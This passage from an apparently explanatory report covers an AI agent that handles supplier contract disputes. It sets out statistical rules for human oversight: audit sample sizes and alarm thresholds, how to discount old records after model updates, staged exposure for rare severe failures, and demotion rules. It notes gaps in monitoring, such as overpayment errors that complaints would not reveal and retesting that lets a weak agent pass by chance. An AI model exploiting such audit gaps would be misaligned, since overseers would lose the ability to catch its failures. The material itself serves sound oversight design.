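For contract disputes, the disagreement makes little practical difference. A manager who waits for 95% posterior confidence would promote the agent after 37 disputes without a failure or 55 with one failure, while Wald's test requires 39 or 56. The Bayesian count includes the 12 disputes already handled, which saves some time. Using the posterior mean instead of the 95% requirement makes a much larger difference. Starting from Beta(18, 2), the mean passes 91.7% after only five straight successes, and an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 59% chance of achieving that. The expected cost of the next dispute may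 justify promotion at that point, but that calculation doesn't include what the manager would learn from further reviews.

### What the organisation stops learning

As long as a clerk approves every action, each dispute produces a graded result. If the agent then acts alone and a clerk checks one dispute in ten, 100 disputes a month produce only ten graded results.

Complaints can't replace the missing results, because suppliers will write in when they are paid too little but may keep quiet when they are paid too much. An agent that started overpaying by mistake could therefore appear to improve.

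Suppose the agent now handles 500 disputes a week and normally fails on 5% of them. A clerk audits a random sample each week and raises an alarm if the number of failures in it reaches a set threshold.

| Audits a week | Alarm at | False alarm in a normal week | Alarm if the failure rate doubles to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 failures | 9% | 26% |
| 50 | 5 failures | 10% | 57% |
| 50 | 6 failures | 4% | 38% |
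| 100 | 9 failures | 6% | 68% |

With 50 audits a week and an alarm at five failures, the organisation would get a false alarm about every ten weeks. It would catch a doubling of the failure rate within three weeks 92% of the time. If it instead added up four weeks of audits and raised the alarm at 15 failures, it would catch a doubling about 90% of the time, with an 8% chance of a false alarm, but it would have to wait a month.

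The costs from the previous section help to choose among these options. At $6 each, 50 audits cost $300 a week. If the failure rate has doubled, letting the agent continue alone would cost $600 a week more than full review. If it is still 5%, full review would waste $1,200 a week. An alarm should therefore trigger a larger audit first, unless it involves a severe failure.

Audits of this size can detect changes only in ordinary failures. If one dispute in 1,000 ended in a severe failure, a weekly sample of 50 would include such a failure about 5% of the time. The payment cap and the approval of binding replies therefore have to stay in place after promotion.

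### When the agent changes

Eventually the model's developer will release a new version, or the organisation will change a prompt or a tool. Either change creates a new configuration, and the organisation must then decide whether to keep, discount or discard the old record.

Medical statisticians often discount old data with a *power prior*, which counts each old result as a fraction *a* of a new one. With the 12 old successes, the prior for the new version is Beta(18 + 12*a*, 2).

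| Fraction of the old dispute record kept | Estimate for the new version | Chance of a rate below 90% | New disputes without a failure needed for 95% confidence of exceeding 91.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 42% | 37 |
| Half | 92.3% | 27% | 31 |
| All | 93.75% | 17% | 25 |

The estimate stays above the cost threshold only if a is more than one third. The organisation can therefore let the new version act alone from the first day only if it thinks an old result is worth more than a third of a new one.

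Keeping a fixed fraction of the old record works badly when that record is long. Suppose the old version had gone on to handle 200 disputes, with 190 successes, and its replacement has succeeded on 9 of its first 12. Keeping half the old record gives an estimate of 92.4%, because the old results still count as 100 against only 12 new ones. Discarding the old record gives 84.4%.

Actuaries handle this with *shifting risk parameters*, the subject of a 1998 paper by Mahler. The idea is that a customer's true risk drifts over time, so older results say less about the present. For an agent, let r be the correlation between the true success rates of successive versions on the same family. Before the new version has any results, the old record gets a weight of:

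r × n / (n + K)

That weight never exceeds r, however large n becomes. With r = 0.8 and K = 20, the weights that give the smallest average squared error are 0.58 for the old version's 95%, 0.20 for the new version's 75% and 0.22 for the collective mean of 90%. The estimate is 89.9%, which is below the threshold, so the organisation would bring back the reviewers.

The value of r is hard to set. An organisation that has been through several updates can estimate it from its own families. Other organisations have to guess, and the published evidence gives little reason to guess high. Rabanser and colleagues found slow progress in reliability, which is a reason for caution, but they did not measure how often an update makes an agent worse at a particular job.

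She and Lin have more direct evidence about reusing old results. Their analytics agent changed constantly, and they tried to save time by caching results. If a question had nearly always passed or nearly always failed over the previous seven days, they assumed the same result again and ran only the remaining questions. When they ran about 20% of the benchmark this way, the average error was 7.4 percentage points. Running a similar share without caching gave an average error of 2.7 points with a fixed set of 100 questions and 2.9 with a random 100. Caching was still less accurate when they ran 69% of the questions.

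Some of that error has nothing to do with updates, because caching at its loosest setting counted a question that had passed 70% of the time as a certain pass. Even so, the result is a reason to rerun a sample of tasks rather than assume that old results still hold. Caching did put different versions in roughly the right order, so it can help a developer choose between them, but it is a poor way to estimate a failure rate.

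The back-office organisation's results on its 1,000 stored tasks from Families A to E also all came from the old version, so the 90% starting point needs checking too. The organisation can rerun a sample from each family on the new version and compare the results task by task. Suppose a full rerun shows that the new version fixes 30 of the 100 old failures and breaks 15 old successes, which raises the overall rate to 91.5%. If 12 of the 15 new failures and only 4 of the 30 fixes are in Family D, that family's rate falls from 88% to 84%, a decline that comparing only the overall averages would not show.

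Stored tasks become less useful as staff adjust prompts to pass them, so the sample should include recent work.

### Letting a clean record earn more exposure

For rare, severe failures, the organisation can limit how many disputes the agent handles at each stage. Salako and Muhammad describe *confidence bootstrapping*, a method that Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini developed for self-driving cars. It uses conservative Bayesian inference to put a lower bound on the probability of getting through the next period without a failure. Early deployment is kept small to contain the risk, and each period without a failure supports a longer one.

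A simplified version shows why this can work. Suppose the organisation has a starting confidence c that severe failures are so rare that none will occur in the whole period it is planning for. Otherwise, the failure rate is some unknown q. After n disputes without a severe failure, the chance of another m without one is:

[c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ]

Nobody knows q, so the cautious choice is the value that gives the lowest chance. With c at 90%, the worst-case risk of a severe failure in the next stage is as follows.

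| Length of the next stage | Worst-case risk of a severe failure during it |
|---|---|
| First stage, no record yet | 10% |
| A tenth of the record so far | 0.4% |
| As long as the record so far | 2.6% |
| Ten times the record so far | 7.3% |

After the first stage, the risk depends only on how long the next stage is compared with the record so far. An agent with 100 clean disputes could handle 100 more, then 200, then 400, with a worst-case risk of 2.6% each time. Going straight from 100 to 1,000 would nearly triple that risk.

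As with any conservative Bayesian calculation, the table is of little use unless the organisation has evidence for the starting 90%. The calculation also assumes that the agent's configuration and the kind of work stay the same, so the next stage should be shorter after an update or a change in the mix of disputes.

### Demotion rules

An estimate based on a long record reacts slowly when an agent gets worse, because it averages all the results as if the agent's success rate had never changed. Suppose audits have found 475 successes in 500 disputes, and the next week's 50 include ten failures. An agent with a 5% failure rate would have a week that bad less than once in 5,000 weeks, but the overall success rate falls only from 95% to 93.6%, still above the threshold.

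In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) propose a method designed to lower confidence faster than it raises it. They split an assessor's opinion of a safety claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Periods without a violation raise belief gradually. When a safety measure crosses its limit, the method immediately moves some belief to disbelief. It leaves uncertainty unchanged because a violation is evidence against the claim rather than a lack of evidence.

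The method's developers demonstrated it on software that detects traffic cones in a simulator, so it has not yet been shown to work in real operation. They also acknowledge that the result is not a Bayesian posterior, so an organisation can't use it as the success rate in the cost formula. It is simpler to keep the ordinary estimate for planning and write separate rules for demotion.

Utah has such a rule. Companies must report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure within 24 hours. The report triggers an immediate pause, even if the event might have been bad luck, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription.

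For the back-office agent, once it handles 500 disputes a week, the rules could look like this:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A severe failure, or one that only the payment cap stopped | A clerk approves every action from that day |
| Five failures in a week's 50 audits | Audit 100 more disputes; if nine or more fail, a clerk approves every action |
| A kind of dispute that the record doesn't cover | A clerk handles that kind, and the level for the rest stays the same |
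| A new model, prompt, tool or permission | A clerk approves every action until the organisation has rerun the stored tasks and estimated the new success rate |
| Two weeks without audits | A clerk checks every finished dispute until audits resume |

The organisation should write these rules before it promotes the agent, while nobody has to defend a recent decision or find reviewers at short notice. It also has to keep enough trained reviewers to carry them out, because the rules can't take effect if the clerks who used to approve disputes have moved to other jobs.

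Demotion can apply to only part of a family. Utah removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from Doctronic's list and let the rest of the pilot continue. An organisation can likewise demote an agent only for amended contracts or a particular supplier if the failures have a clear common feature.

The rules should also state how an agent can regain its level. If it can retake the same test after each refusal or demotion, a 90% agent with a 5.1% chance of passing each attempt has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five. The organisation should therefore require a specific fix, such as access to the missing contract amendments, before another attempt, and treat the corrected agent as a new configuration.
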